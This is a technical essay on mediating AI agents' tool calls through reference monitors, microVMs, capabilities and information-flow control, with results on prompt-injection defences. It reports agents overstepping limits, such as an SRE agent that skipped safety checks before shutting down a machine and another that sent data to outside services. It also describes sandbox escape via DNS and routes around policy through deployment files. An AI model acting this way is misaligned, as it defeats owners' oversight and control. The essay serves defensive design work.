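Whichever design the owner picks, the website agent has to affect something outside its virtual machine to get the new home page to visitors. When the agent reads its disk, the parent partition's storage provider checks the request and performs the read itself. A mediating layer can handle tool calls the same way. It runs outside the agent, receives each call, decides whether to allow it, and carries out allowed calls using its own access to files and servers.

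*Microsoft Execution Containers* describes a website agent with specific permissions that a mediating layer could enforce. The agent may edit the site's repository, which holds the site's files and their history. It may read but not change the settings of the production server, the machine that serves the live site. It has no other access unless somebody grants it.

### One tool call, step by step

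Suppose the agent needs to know which folder the live server takes its images from, so it makes a tool call to read the server's configuration file. The seven steps below combine practices from several systems, and few systems perform all seven.

1. **Identify the caller.** The layer works out which agent sent the call and who that agent is working for. It shouldn't rely on a name in the call, because the agent can write any name there. If each agent's virtual machine has its own channel to the host, the channel identifies the agent. For agents that run as ordinary programs, Microsoft says that Windows can tag their processes.
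2. **Resolve names to real objects.** The layer turns "the server configuration" into one particular file on one particular server. It follows any links and looks up the server's network address once. From then on it uses the result instead of the name, in case the name's meaning changes after the check.
3. **Apply the policy.** The layer looks for a rule that covers this agent, this file and this action. It finds that the agent may read the file.
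4. **Attach credentials.** The layer adds the login for the server, which the agent has never had. A read-only login is best, because the server would then refuse a change even if the layer allowed one by mistake.
5. **Perform the action.** The layer fetches the file itself, from the address it has already checked.
6. **Inspect the result.** The file may contain a database password, which the layer should remove, or text that could act as a prompt injection.
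7. **Record the decision.** The layer writes down the caller, the file, the action, the rule and the outcome, somewhere the agent can't edit.

The agent now learns that the live server keeps its images in a different folder from the one named in the home page. It could correct the page or change the server's setting. A call to correct the page goes through the same steps and succeeds. If the agent tries to change the setting instead, the layer refuses the call at step 3 without attaching a login, records the refusal, and tells the agent, which can still correct the page.

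The second step is easy to get wrong because one file can have several names. Docker warns that its file policies check only the path inside the shared folder. If a file there is also linked from elsewhere on the host, any change the agent makes to it appears in both places. Docker's clone mode prevents this by giving the agent a read-only view of the original project.

The third step may depend on what the agent did earlier. An agent that has read customer records, for example, might lose its permission to contact outside servers. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks such facts. The monitor pauses each call, works out the state it would lead to, and blocks the call if the policy forbids that state. Otherwise it runs the tool and saves the new state.

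Inspecting a tool's result takes time, but it's the last chance to stop hostile text before the model reads it. Anthropic sends the tool calls of Claude Code and Cowork through proxies that can inspect results, and says a small, fast model is good enough for the job. Inspection can't show whether a result is true, so if a tool server falsely reports that it saved a file, the layer's record will contain the false report.

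Developers often have to assemble much of this themselves. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared what Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer developers who build on their models. All four let developers define the required structure of a tool call. Only OpenAI supplied a ready-made sandbox for running tools, while the others mostly described how customers could build one. A structure check is like checking the format of a VMBus message. It can confirm that a call contains a file name, but not that the agent is allowed to open that file.

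### Scripts and the operations inside them

A single tool call may run a build script that performs hundreds of operations. A layer that sees just the call can only allow or refuse the whole script. Two recent systems check each operation instead.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts a tool's system calls before the kernel executes them and sends its network requests through a proxy. A language model judges whether each operation is safe and necessary for the task. The system saves each decision and reuses it if the same request recurs during the job. If a build script tries to read a password file, AgentBouncer can block that operation and let the rest of the script continue.

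*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) runs the whole agent in a microVM and checks file and network operations as they leave the VM. A file write looks the same at that point whether it came from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote. The checks add about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

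Moving the check lower exposes more of the agent's operations to the layer but gives it less information about their purpose, a disadvantage shared by monitoring a guest from the parent partition. Both systems therefore give their decision-making model a description of the user's task along with the operation.

### Paths around the layer

The seven steps work only if the agent can't reach the production server another way. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a proxy that starts every MCP server itself, so the agent can talk to those servers only through the proxy. The proxy can check every tool call only if the agent has no other shell or web tool. With an ordinary command line and unrestricted network access, the website agent could contact the production server directly.

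A tool server can also let an agent bypass the mediating layer. Docker runs some MCP servers on the host, outside the agent's microVM. If one of them has the owner's login for the production server, its code determines what a call does there. The mediating layer may approve a request to "refresh the site" when nothing in the request shows that the tool rewrites the configuration.

Helper processes are harder to spot because they may run hours later on another machine. Many repositories contain a deployment file, which an automatic service follows to publish the site whenever somebody saves a change. If that service can write the server's configuration, an agent with permission to edit the repository can change the configuration by editing the deployment file. One rule in the policy would then permit a change that another forbids. The owner has to protect the deployment file or stop the service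 from writing the configuration.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through the domain name system (DNS), which the sandbox's network filter didn't cover.

It takes a lot of work to find every such path on an ordinary operating system. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, tried to list them all for an experimental operating system designed around a check on tool calls. An earlier version of the paper said that the check covered all of 123 paths. Son withdrew that claim after a recount, which found 59 paths from agents to the system:

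| Paths from agents to the system | Number |
|---|---|
| Covered by a check | 43 |
| No check needed, because they only read or touch nothing protected | 10 |
| Reach protected resources without a check | 6 |
| Total | 59 |

Son wrote the whole system and it still had six gaps, so a laptop owner is unlikely to do better by listing paths and closing them one at a time.

A virtual machine makes the job much smaller, because a guest gets only the devices its owner configures. If the owner leaves out the network card and provides one channel to the mediating layer, the owner has to check that channel and the hypervisor, instead of everything a program can do on Windows or Linux. This works only for paths that begin inside the guest, so it doesn't restrict an MCP server on the host or a deployment service elsewhere.

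### Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system built on this idea. Each job runs in its own Firecracker microVM, which has no network card and can communicate with the host only over vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host. A program on the host handles everything that crosses the channel. It calls a separate program, the signer, which the agent can't contact. The signer applies a policy and signs a record of each decision.

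| What crosses the boundary | What happens on the host | What the signed record contains |
|---|---|---|
| A command started from the host | The signer allows or denies the exact command | The command and how it ended |
| A network connection | The host checks the address, and the signer decides | The destination and the decision |
| A credential | The host replaces a placeholder with the real value | The credential's name and the destination, never its value |
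| A request to an AI model | The host treats it as a network connection | The destination, the result and the size |
| A changed file | The signer decides on each file | The file's path and a fingerprint of its contents |

To start the website job, the owner lists the sites that the agent may contact. The host copies the project into the guest without its history or any files that usually hold credentials. When the agent wants to install a package, it gives the host the name of the package site. The host looks up the site's address and refuses to connect if the address belongs to a private network or to the host itself. Otherwise, it connects to the exact address it checked. The guest has no network card, so it can't contact the internet's naming system, but it doesn't need to because the host does the lookup.

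If the agent tries to connect to a site that isn't on the list and the signer doesn't reject the request, the connection waits up to two minutes for approval from a person on the host, which nothing in the guest can give.

The agent also needs to log in to the service that hosts the repository. It receives a placeholder, a random string that its ordinary tools can use as the password. The host swaps in the real password only when the placeholder appears in one agreed part of a request to one of the named sites. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in a request to those sites, the host blocks the request. The host also removes the real password from replies, in case a site echoes it. By default, the host doesn't read encrypted traffic to other permitted sites, so the agent could send them the placeholder, but it would be useless to whoever received it.

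When the job ends, software in the guest produces a list of the agent's changes, which the host saves and treats as untrusted input. The signer checks each changed file, and the host writes nothing unless the signer allows them all. The signer might allow the new home page immediately, but a change to the deployment file needs the owner's explicit consent because Ghosh's system treats files that control later automatic steps as sensitive. This requirement blocks the route to the server's configuration described above, provided the owner reads the change before consenting. If a write fails halfway through, the system lists the files it has already written but doesn't restore the old versions.

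Each signed record is linked to the one before it, so anyone with the exported file can detect later changes without contacting the owner. The system won't start without a signer, refuses all further actions if the signer stops responding, and shuts down the guest if it loses a record that a reviewer would need.

An intact record shows what the signer signed, but not whether the job went well or the signer was honest. In every run that Ghosh published, the signer ran under the same user account as the rest of the host software, so another program under that account could have forged a record, though the agent couldn't. Running the signer under its own account would help, and having a second machine countersign the records would expose later rewriting.

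Ghosh ran 13 checks of the complete system on 26 October 2026, including a blocked connection, a credential swap and a set of returned files. All 13 passed, in 28.5 seconds including the time to download and start the guest. A demonstration run produced 102 signed records, including decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections. The records show that the system refused two connections, one of them after nobody approved it.

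Ghosh also fed large amounts of malformed input to the code that reads data from the guest and from outside sites, and fixed the nine faults this exposed. The most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong site while the record listed the right one. This is a good reason not to treat a signed record as proof of what happened on the network.

Each protection worked in the cases Ghosh tested. Nobody has yet put a capable agent in the system and told it to escape, and Ghosh hasn't measured how much the checks slow down ordinary work. This first version also runs Firecracker without the extra host-side confinement its developers provide.

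The system has two limits by design. It doesn't record what programs do inside the guest unless something crosses the boundary, so a script that runs a hundred commands may leave a single entry. It also controls which sites the agent may contact, but not what the agent sends them. That isn't enough to enforce Microsoft's rule for the production server, because reading the configuration and changing it may both involve the same address. The owner would have to give the host a read-only login for that server, so that the server refuses any change.

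### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft has applied many of the same ideas in a commercial product. Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services (SRE stands for site reliability engineering). Its engineers Mehta and Agarwal explain in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) why they rebuilt it after a year in production. Four incidents persuaded them, none of which involved an attacker:

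- The agent's temporary login for GitHub expired during an early test. It obtained a new one by asking a researcher to complete a login, and saved it for later use.
- The agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free public service that extracts text.
- The agent came across a customer's password in a repository. It repeated the password in its report and stored it in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
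- The agent was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because a similar case had been safe before.

In the original design, the agent loop, the policy checks, the credentials and the code the model wrote were all on one machine. The agent could read the program meant to control it, and its code could use that machine's network. The agent was instructed not to send data out, but nothing enforced the instruction.

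Microsoft moved the model's code and tools into a separate microVM for each agent and kept the agent loop, the policy and the credentials outside. The microVM can contact only the outside addresses that a rule permits, and the agent can't change the rules. The microVMs come from Container Apps Sandboxes, a service Microsoft has since released to customers, according to InfoQ's *Container Apps Express Reaches GA on a Newly Generally Available Sandbox Layer* (2026).

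Tools in the microVM receive a handle in place of a credential, much like Ghosh's placeholder but with tighter limits. Each handle can be used only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A handle that let the website agent save changes to the site's repository wouldn't work for another repository, and the agent couldn't keep it to use the next day. A proxy outside the microVM checks the handle and adds a short-lived credential to the request.

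This would have prevented the first incident, and the network rules would have prevented the second. The third is harder to prevent, because the password was ordinary text in a file that the agent had permission to read. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets from tool output before the model sees them, but it can remove only those it detects.

Several people can share one SRE Agent. If the agent used the same powerful account for everyone, a junior employee could ask it to do things that the employee couldn't do directly. Microsoft therefore decides before the model starts work which tools, memory and credentials are available, based on the caller's role.

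The fourth incident involved a valid login and a permitted route, so neither the microVM nor the handles would have stopped it. Microsoft relies on human approval for such cases. In August, the agent could read freely but couldn't delete anything, and every change needed a person's consent. Microsoft's documentation also describes an Autonomous mode for customers who have come to trust the agent with a type of problem, which seems to conflict with that requirement.

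Microsoft's account includes no measurements, so it is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how well the new design works. Microsoft says it has also closed two other gaps. The first let the agent carry out one blocked action through a different route that skipped the check, and the second let an MCP server expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it.

### Human approval

Under the policy, the layer allows some calls, refuses others, and holds the rest for a person to approve or refuse. The approval prompt should show the real object and the exact action, and if the person approves, the layer must perform only that action.

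Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic, which suggests that they don't examine many of them closely. Adding a sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, because the agent no longer needed permission for actions that the sandbox confined.

Neither figure measures mistakes. Most of the approved requests may have been harmless, and fewer prompts don't guarantee that users read the remaining ones. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often than new users did. Experienced users seem to watch for problems instead of judging each step, which works only if they notice a problem in time.

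Approval is better kept for the few cases that fixed rules can't settle. In the website job, the owner doesn't need to approve every edit to the home page or every reading of the server's configuration, but a change to the deployment file is worth a prompt. The mediating layer should refuse changes to the server's configuration without prompting, because the policy already forbids them and a tired owner might allow them if asked.

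Someone also has to decide who may approve tool calls. In Azure SRE Agent, an administrator can lend the agent their own permissions for an action it couldn't otherwise perform. According to Microsoft, ordinary users can't do this, the result includes the approving administrator's name, and the action still fails if the administrator lacks the necessary rights.

Hempel and colleagues try to improve the timing of approval. Suppose a stranger's setup guide leads the website agent to add a script that runs whenever someone saves a change to the repository. The script could check spelling or steal passwords. Their monitor keeps the new script in a temporary copy of the files and lets the agent carry on. If the script later tries to send a private key to an outside server, the monitor blocks the request, and the script's reviewer can take that attempt into account. The owner's real files stay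 unchanged in the meantime.

This works for file changes and for some network requests. If the agent needs a web page before it can continue, someone has to decide whether to allow the request before it is sent.

The reviewer can be a person, but in the tests it was a language model, GPT-4.1. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, the system cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. With no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about the same as without protection. A stricter version that refused every uncertain action was not measurably safer and completed only 42.7% of tasks. On another test, where the attacker kept rewriting the hostile text, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

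Those results are encouraging for the monitor's method of deciding on tool calls, but the evaluation didn't test the microVM. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so the researchers connected their monitor to the simulation instead of to a real guest's files and network. They also call the 8.8% a lower bound, because the attacker in that test could see only whether each attempt had worked.

### Anderson's conditions again

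A mediating layer is a reference monitor for tool calls, so it should check every call, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to review in full.

Tracekit Box comes close to meeting the first condition for what leaves the guest, because the guest has no other exit, but it doesn't meet the condition for what happens afterwards at a permitted site. The two gaps that Microsoft closed in Azure SRE Agent were both failures to check everything, even though the product's engineers had set out to do so.

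The second condition rules out any check the agent can edit. The four OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues tested all fail it, because an attacker who took over the code that processes incoming text would also control the file checks. A written instruction to the model is even weaker. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that the instruction reaches the model in the same input as the hostile text it is supposed to control. Moving the check to another model outside the agent helps, but that model must still read text the agent can influence.

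Hempel and colleagues limit what the reviewing model can do. It can release only actions that the fixed policy has left undecided, so it can't overturn a refusal. Even if an attacker persuades the model to approve everything, the agent can't change the production server's configuration as long as the owner has written a rule against it.

The size requirement is the hardest to meet here, as it was for Hyper-V. Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines of code, roughly a quarter as many as Microsoft's hypervisor. But it also depends on Firecracker, the signer and the host's entire operating system, so its trusted computing base is far too large to examine completely.

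*Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose central checks come with proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The proofs apply to the rules the owner has installed, so if those rules let the agent edit the whole repository and don't mention the deployment file, the monitor will always allow changes to that file.

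## Why tool calls are harder to mediate than device requests

Suppose the website agent makes two requests that each carry 4,096 bytes. One writes eight blocks to its virtual disk. The other is a web request to the site's hosting company, a destination the owner has approved. The parent partition can check the disk write from its block numbers and length, because the write harms nobody else whatever the bytes contain. A mediating layer can check the web request's address and format just as easily, but the harm also depends on whether the bytes are the new home page, a list of customers or an instruction to delete the site, whose account at the hosting company receives them, and what the company's software does next.

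### A fixed protocol and an open-ended one

A virtual disk accepts a handful of commands, and the fields of each command determine its whole effect. With tool calls, a hosting company may offer hundreds of functions at one address and add more after the owner has approved that address. A mediation layer that checks only the address permits all of them.

The layer could learn the format of every function, but that wouldn't be enough to determine whether the agent should be calling it. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a checker for agents that change orders and issue refunds, separates whether an action is permitted from whether it is well formed. A refund request can be well formed and still be wrong because nobody authorised it or the customer has already been refunded. Checking for this requires the shop's records and the agent's earlier actions, which aren't in the request.

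Command lines are even more open-ended. Some products compare the text of each command with a list of patterns. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) call this brittle because the check has to handle every way of writing a command and can't follow what a program does after the command starts it. Users also tend to think about files ("the agent may change anything in this folder"), while the approval prompt shows them a long line of shell code.

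A simple request format isn't enough for mediation either. Some agents operate a computer through its screen, and their basic action is a click at a pair of coordinates, which is simpler than a disk command. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a hostile site, depending on what the screen shows. A mediating layer that receives only the coordinates has almost nothing to check.

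### Owned resources and borrowed authority

The child partition owns every block of its virtual disk, but most tool calls act on things that belong to the user or to other people. These calls work because the agent can use somebody's login, which creates a problem that long predates AI agents.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, so that it could keep statistics there, but the same directory held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it sufficient, and let the compiler overwrite the records.

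The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular write. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

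An agent is in much the same position, because it acts with its owner's login while it reads text from strangers. When it sends an email, the mail service finds the login valid whether the owner or a web page prompted the email.

The parent partition is also a deputy, but it avoids the confusion by translating every page number through the mappings of the guest that sent it. File paths and email addresses, however, refer to the same file or mailbox no matter who supplies them.

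Account names on a shared service have the same weakness, as Anthropic learned from an outside report about Claude Cowork. Files from a user's workspace had gone to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork must contact Anthropic's service to function, so that address was on the list of approved destinations and the network proxy let the traffic through. The sandbox worked as designed, but its rule checked only the destination address, not which account received the files.

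Anthropic now has a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session token issued to that machine. This makes the web request more like a disk write, because the bytes arrive in the user's own account, whatever they contain. Anthropic also now treats approving an address as permission to use every function available there.

The remedy has two limitations. A request from Cowork looks to the servers like one from any other customer, so the proxy has to run inside the virtual machine, where an agent with administrator rights might interfere with it. The check also relies on a token that Anthropic issues, so the website owner would need a different check for the hosting company and another for each remaining service on the list.

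### Effects outside the virtual machine

If the owner takes a snapshot of the virtual machine before the agent starts, restoring it undoes every disk write, including the ones nobody noticed. It does not undo changes the agent made on the hosting company's servers. The owner can put the old home page back, but some visitors may already have ordered at the wrong price. The owner also can't take back an email that someone has read or a customer list that a stranger has seen.

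A check on tool calls therefore has to be right before the call goes out, while a check on disk writes can be lenient. Retrying a tool call is also riskier, because sending the same payment twice costs the owner money, whereas writing the same data to the same disk block a second time changes nothing.

Even a correct refusal can do harm if it comes late. Suppose an agent is allowed to take a website offline and rewrite it, but is then refused permission to bring it back online. The site stays down even though each decision followed the policy.

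### Replies that can redirect the agent

The result of a tool call goes to the model, which uses it to choose the next action, so permission to read a web page also gives the page's author a chance to influence every later call. When the agent's guest reads its disk, by contrast, the bytes that the parent returns don't affect which requests the parent will accept next.

The influence spreads further when agents work in teams. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a team of agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. If a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction, the agent that reads email may repeat it to the agent that checks invoices, which may repeat it to the coordinator, all through permitted messages.

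The misleading text can also come through the user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, an employee pasted in someone else's prompt, and Claude Code sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. According to Anthropic, the model's defences compare the agent's actions with what the user wants, so they had nothing unusual to detect when the instructions came from the user. A human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access work in such a case.

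After the exercise, staff shared the prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read that system. Anthropic added a marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Narrower tools

One response is to make the protocol less open-ended. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database much more widely than one that can write to a live system. The website owner could likewise replace general access to the hosting company with two tools, one that uploads a page and one that reads the server's configuration.

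Alhindi applies this to the team that pays suppliers. Each agent and each tool runs in its own isolated compartment on seL4, the formally verified microkernel. The bank tool has separate functions for approving and making a payment. One agent can call only the first and another only the second, so neither can pay anyone alone. The agent that reads email can't call the bank tool. The kernel also gives the bank tool a number identifying the caller, which the caller can't change, so the tool's records show which agent approved each payment.

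In the AgentDojo tests, limiting agents in this way cut successful prompt injections from 48% to 7%, and the agents still completed their tasks. When Alhindi assumed the attacker fully controlled the agent's code, the kernel blocked 73% of attacks. The rest presumably needed only permissions the agent held for its job.

This works best for a team with one fixed job, because the designer must decide which agent can call which tool before the system starts. A general assistant needs different tools for each request, so it usually ends up with most of them. Even with narrow tools, a permitted call can be wrong. Alhindi acknowledges that the approving agent can still approve a false invoice.

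### Permissions tied to objects

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have supplied one for the output file. The customer would have had no capability for the billing file to pass on, so the compiler would not have needed a rule about which names to refuse.

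Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different, even though Anderson's table of subjects and objects may seem to express the same permissions as capabilities.

Zhou and colleagues built file capabilities for agents that act by writing programs. To open a file, the agent's program needs a value that stands for a folder, and a path written as text isn't enough. Only the surrounding software can create such a value from scratch. From the value for the website's folder, the program can derive one for the home page. If it tries to derive one for a file elsewhere, the software follows any links, sees that the file is outside the folder, and refuses. The agent can pass a narrower value to a helper agent, which then has less access than its parent. Like a guest's page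 numbers, these values can refer only to what the holder already has.

The designer of a capability decides how specific it is. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which examines how different agent defences fit together, notes that a capability may authorise an agent to use a tool without fixing the destination. For example, permission to send email would let the website agent write to anyone. The single-use handles in Azure SRE Agent are stricter because each one covers one destination and one operation.

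### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data has an effect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. Anything made from several pieces is untrusted if any piece is, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. For example, if the owner and the accountant may read the customer list, and the owner and the designer may read the design notes, then only the owner may read a summary of both.

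Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two rules that they say cover most practical cases. An agent may take an action with consequences if it decided on the action without having read untrusted text. It may also use a tool that sends data out if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

The difficulty is that an ordinary agent reads untrusted text almost immediately. After that, all its decisions count as untrusted, and it can do very little. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids this by giving the planning and the reading to different models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose the website owner asks the agent to send the draft home page to the designer, whose address is in a shared notes file:

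1. **Plan.** A planning model sees the owner's request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the notes, find the designer's address, send the draft there.
2. **Run.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program line by line and makes the tool calls itself. It labels the notes with their source and permitted readers.
3. **Extract.** A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address in a variable with the labels of the notes. The planning model never sees it.
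4. **Check.** Before sending the draft, the interpreter runs a policy function, which examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction to delete the site, hidden in the notes, has no effect because the program has no step that deletes anything. The hidden text could still make the second model return a stranger's address, but the policy function can catch this if it requires a message's recipient to come from a trusted source.

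But the same rule also blocks the designer's real address, because that came from the notes too. The label records only where a value came from, not whether it is correct.

### What CaMeL costs

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks, and it completed 49. Another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, a problem that a stronger model might reduce. CaMeL's rules blocked most of the other 26, even though the test included no attacks.

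Two other teams separated the cost of the rules from the cost of planning in advance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, used AgentDojo's banking tasks, and Zhou and colleagues used its tasks for the workplace chat service Slack. Both compared CaMeL with a system of their own:

| System and tasks | Completed, rules off | Completed, rules on | Attacks that succeeded, rules on |
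|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking (two models) | 32 and 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 with each | None in the completed runs |
| Garby and colleagues' Randori, banking (three models) | Rules always on | 31 to 36 of 48 | 2 of 1,296 |
| CaMeL, Slack (four models) | 13 to 17 of 21 | 4 to 6 of 21 | None |
| Zhou and colleagues' ELBA, Slack (four models) | 14 to 18 of 21 | 8 to 10 of 21 | None |

In runs without attacks, turning on CaMeL's rules roughly halved the number of banking tasks it completed and reduced completed Slack tasks even more. The 48 banking runs cover only 16 tasks, each run three times, so small differences mean little, but a drop of about half is large.

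The attack column is weaker evidence for the rules than it looks, because recent models in Zhou and colleagues' runs resisted every standard attack even with the rules off. The team therefore simulated the worst case by making any part of ELBA that read a planted instruction carry it out. With the rules off, between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the rules on, none succeeded in 735 runs per model, but ELBA completed only 40 to 48% of its tasks, down from 67 to 76%. The simulation is much better evidence for the rules because its result doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack.

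An agent that must plan its tool calls before reading any data can't do some tasks. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls will complete it whatever the data contains. Sending the draft to an address in the notes is data-independent, but "Do today's jobs on my to-do list" isn't, because the agent can't choose its tools until it has read the list.

Tool calls are much harder to mediate when an agent works through a screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that click, so the planner had to prepare for every pop-up and failed click. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The team left out rules about data because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

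### CaMeL's successors

The newer systems are designed to recover the lost tasks. ELBA lets an agent read data and then write another program under the same or stricter rules. ELBA can therefore handle tasks like the to-do list, but it takes about three times as long as CaMeL.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would count human approvals as well as completed tasks, because agents without such rules usually ask a person before any action with consequences. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans. Before it reads a piece of text, it can also ask the user to vouch for that text. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Compared with FIDES, Costa and colleagues' earlier system, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks on AgentDojo without human help and needed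 up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

In Randori, designed by Garby and colleagues, a planning model writes a program before the agent reads anything untrusted, and that program can mark data as trusted. When they removed this ability, the number of completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. After finding cases in which CaMeL's interpreter loses the labels on data, they wrote Randori's interpreter in Lean and proved that labels follow data correctly through any program it runs. The proof doesn't cover data that a program marks as trusted.

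Both successful attacks on Randori occurred in the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori's labels correctly recorded that the payment details came from the file, but the user had asked the agent to use the details in that file. Debenedetti and colleagues had already said that CaMeL isn't meant to prevent this kind of attack. Garby and colleagues regard it as a limit of the whole approach, which seems right, because no label can distinguish a genuine invoice from a false one in a place the user told the agent to look.

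CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, addresses irreversible effects. It checks the whole plan before the first tool call, so it can enforce rules such as "if the agent takes the site offline, it must later bring it back". CaMeL's rules check one call at a time and can't easily express this. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns details of the violation to the planning model and requests a new plan. It can't check facts known only while the plan runs, such as who has access to a shared file at that moment, so CaMeL's own checks are still needed.

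Most of these systems trust the user's request, so they are exposed to the kind of failure in Anthropic's exercise. Under Kolluri and colleagues' rules, an instruction the user pasted in would count as trusted, and the agent could probably have sent the credentials. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that protects marked files even from a hostile request. TACIT wraps the contents of these files so that the agent's program can process them only with code that has no access to files, the network or the agent's conversation. The result stays wrapped, and only the user can see it.

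Two models each ran 131 trials, and in 11 of these the user asked for secrets. Without the wrapping, one model revealed secrets in 2 of the 11 and the other in 8. With it, neither model revealed secrets in any trial, and they still completed 99.2% and 90.0% of the legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo's own tasks, TACIT blocked all but one injection and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. The guarantee holds only if someone has marked the right files, and it doesn't cover separate programs that the agent starts.

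### Form and purpose

A mediating layer can decide some of the website agent's requests from their form, others from their form and labels, and a few only by considering what they are for:

| Request | What settles it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the virtual disk | The block numbers and length | Nothing that affects others |
| Open a file in the website's folder | The file's real location | Whether its text will mislead the agent |
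| Upload to the owner's own hosting account | The address and the account | Whether the upload is correct |
| Send the draft to an address in the notes | The address's source and the draft's permitted readers | Whether the notes are honest |
| Send customer records to a new accountant | The owner's intention | Whether the owner has been deceived |
| Publish new prices | Whether the prices are right | Whether the person checking makes a mistake |

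A mediator can judge a request by its form alone when the request's fields determine its effect and that effect is limited to things the agent may freely use or damage. Labels extend this to some requests that leave the machine, provided the owner can say in advance which sources to trust and who may read what. Rules set in advance often can't determine whether private information should be released. Kolluri and colleagues ask the user about each release rather than allowing blanket approval, because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

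Designers can reduce the number of requests that need this judgement. If the owner gives the agent a private test copy of the site, with its own account and no customer data, the agent can upload hundreds of versions there under rules that check only the form of each request. The owner then has to judge only the version that goes live.

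## How well these boundaries have held

Every check on what the website agent sends out depends on the agent being unable to leave its virtual machine by another route. There is a long public record of how well Hyper-V prevents such escapes, because Microsoft publishes its security fixes every month and pays outsiders to find flaws. The evidence about capable AI agents is newer and much more limited.

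### What Microsoft undertakes to fix

If a reported flaw in Windows breaches a defined security boundary or feature and is serious enough, Microsoft intends to release an update or guidance "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise, it normally only considers addressing the flaw in the next version of Windows.

The virtual machine boundary is one of ten on Microsoft's list. Its stated goal is to stop a guest from accessing or tampering with another guest's code or data. The goal doesn't mention the host, which the website's owner most wants to protect, but Microsoft clearly means to include it. Microsoft rates a flaw that lets a guest run code on the host as Critical, because it defeats the virtualization boundary.

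Microsoft also lists what it does not defend as a security boundary, including ordinary Windows containers and the separation between an administrator and the Windows kernel. An agent with administrator rights in a Windows guest could therefore take over that guest's kernel without crossing a boundary Microsoft has undertaken to defend, which is another reason not to rely on a monitor that runs under the same kernel as the agent. Microsoft does treat the separation between virtual trust levels as a boundary, so it would intend to fix a flaw that exposed a monitor's private memory in VTL1.

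Members of the Hyper-V Administrators group can manage virtual machines without full administrator rights, but Microsoft doesn't treat the separation between this group and full administrators as a boundary. If an agent loop runs on the host and the owner adds its account to this group so that it can start virtual machines, it would be safest to treat the loop as a full administrator.

Something counts as a boundary only if Microsoft lists it as one. MXC isn't listed under that name, and its preview came with a warning about its status as a boundary.

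### What Microsoft pays for

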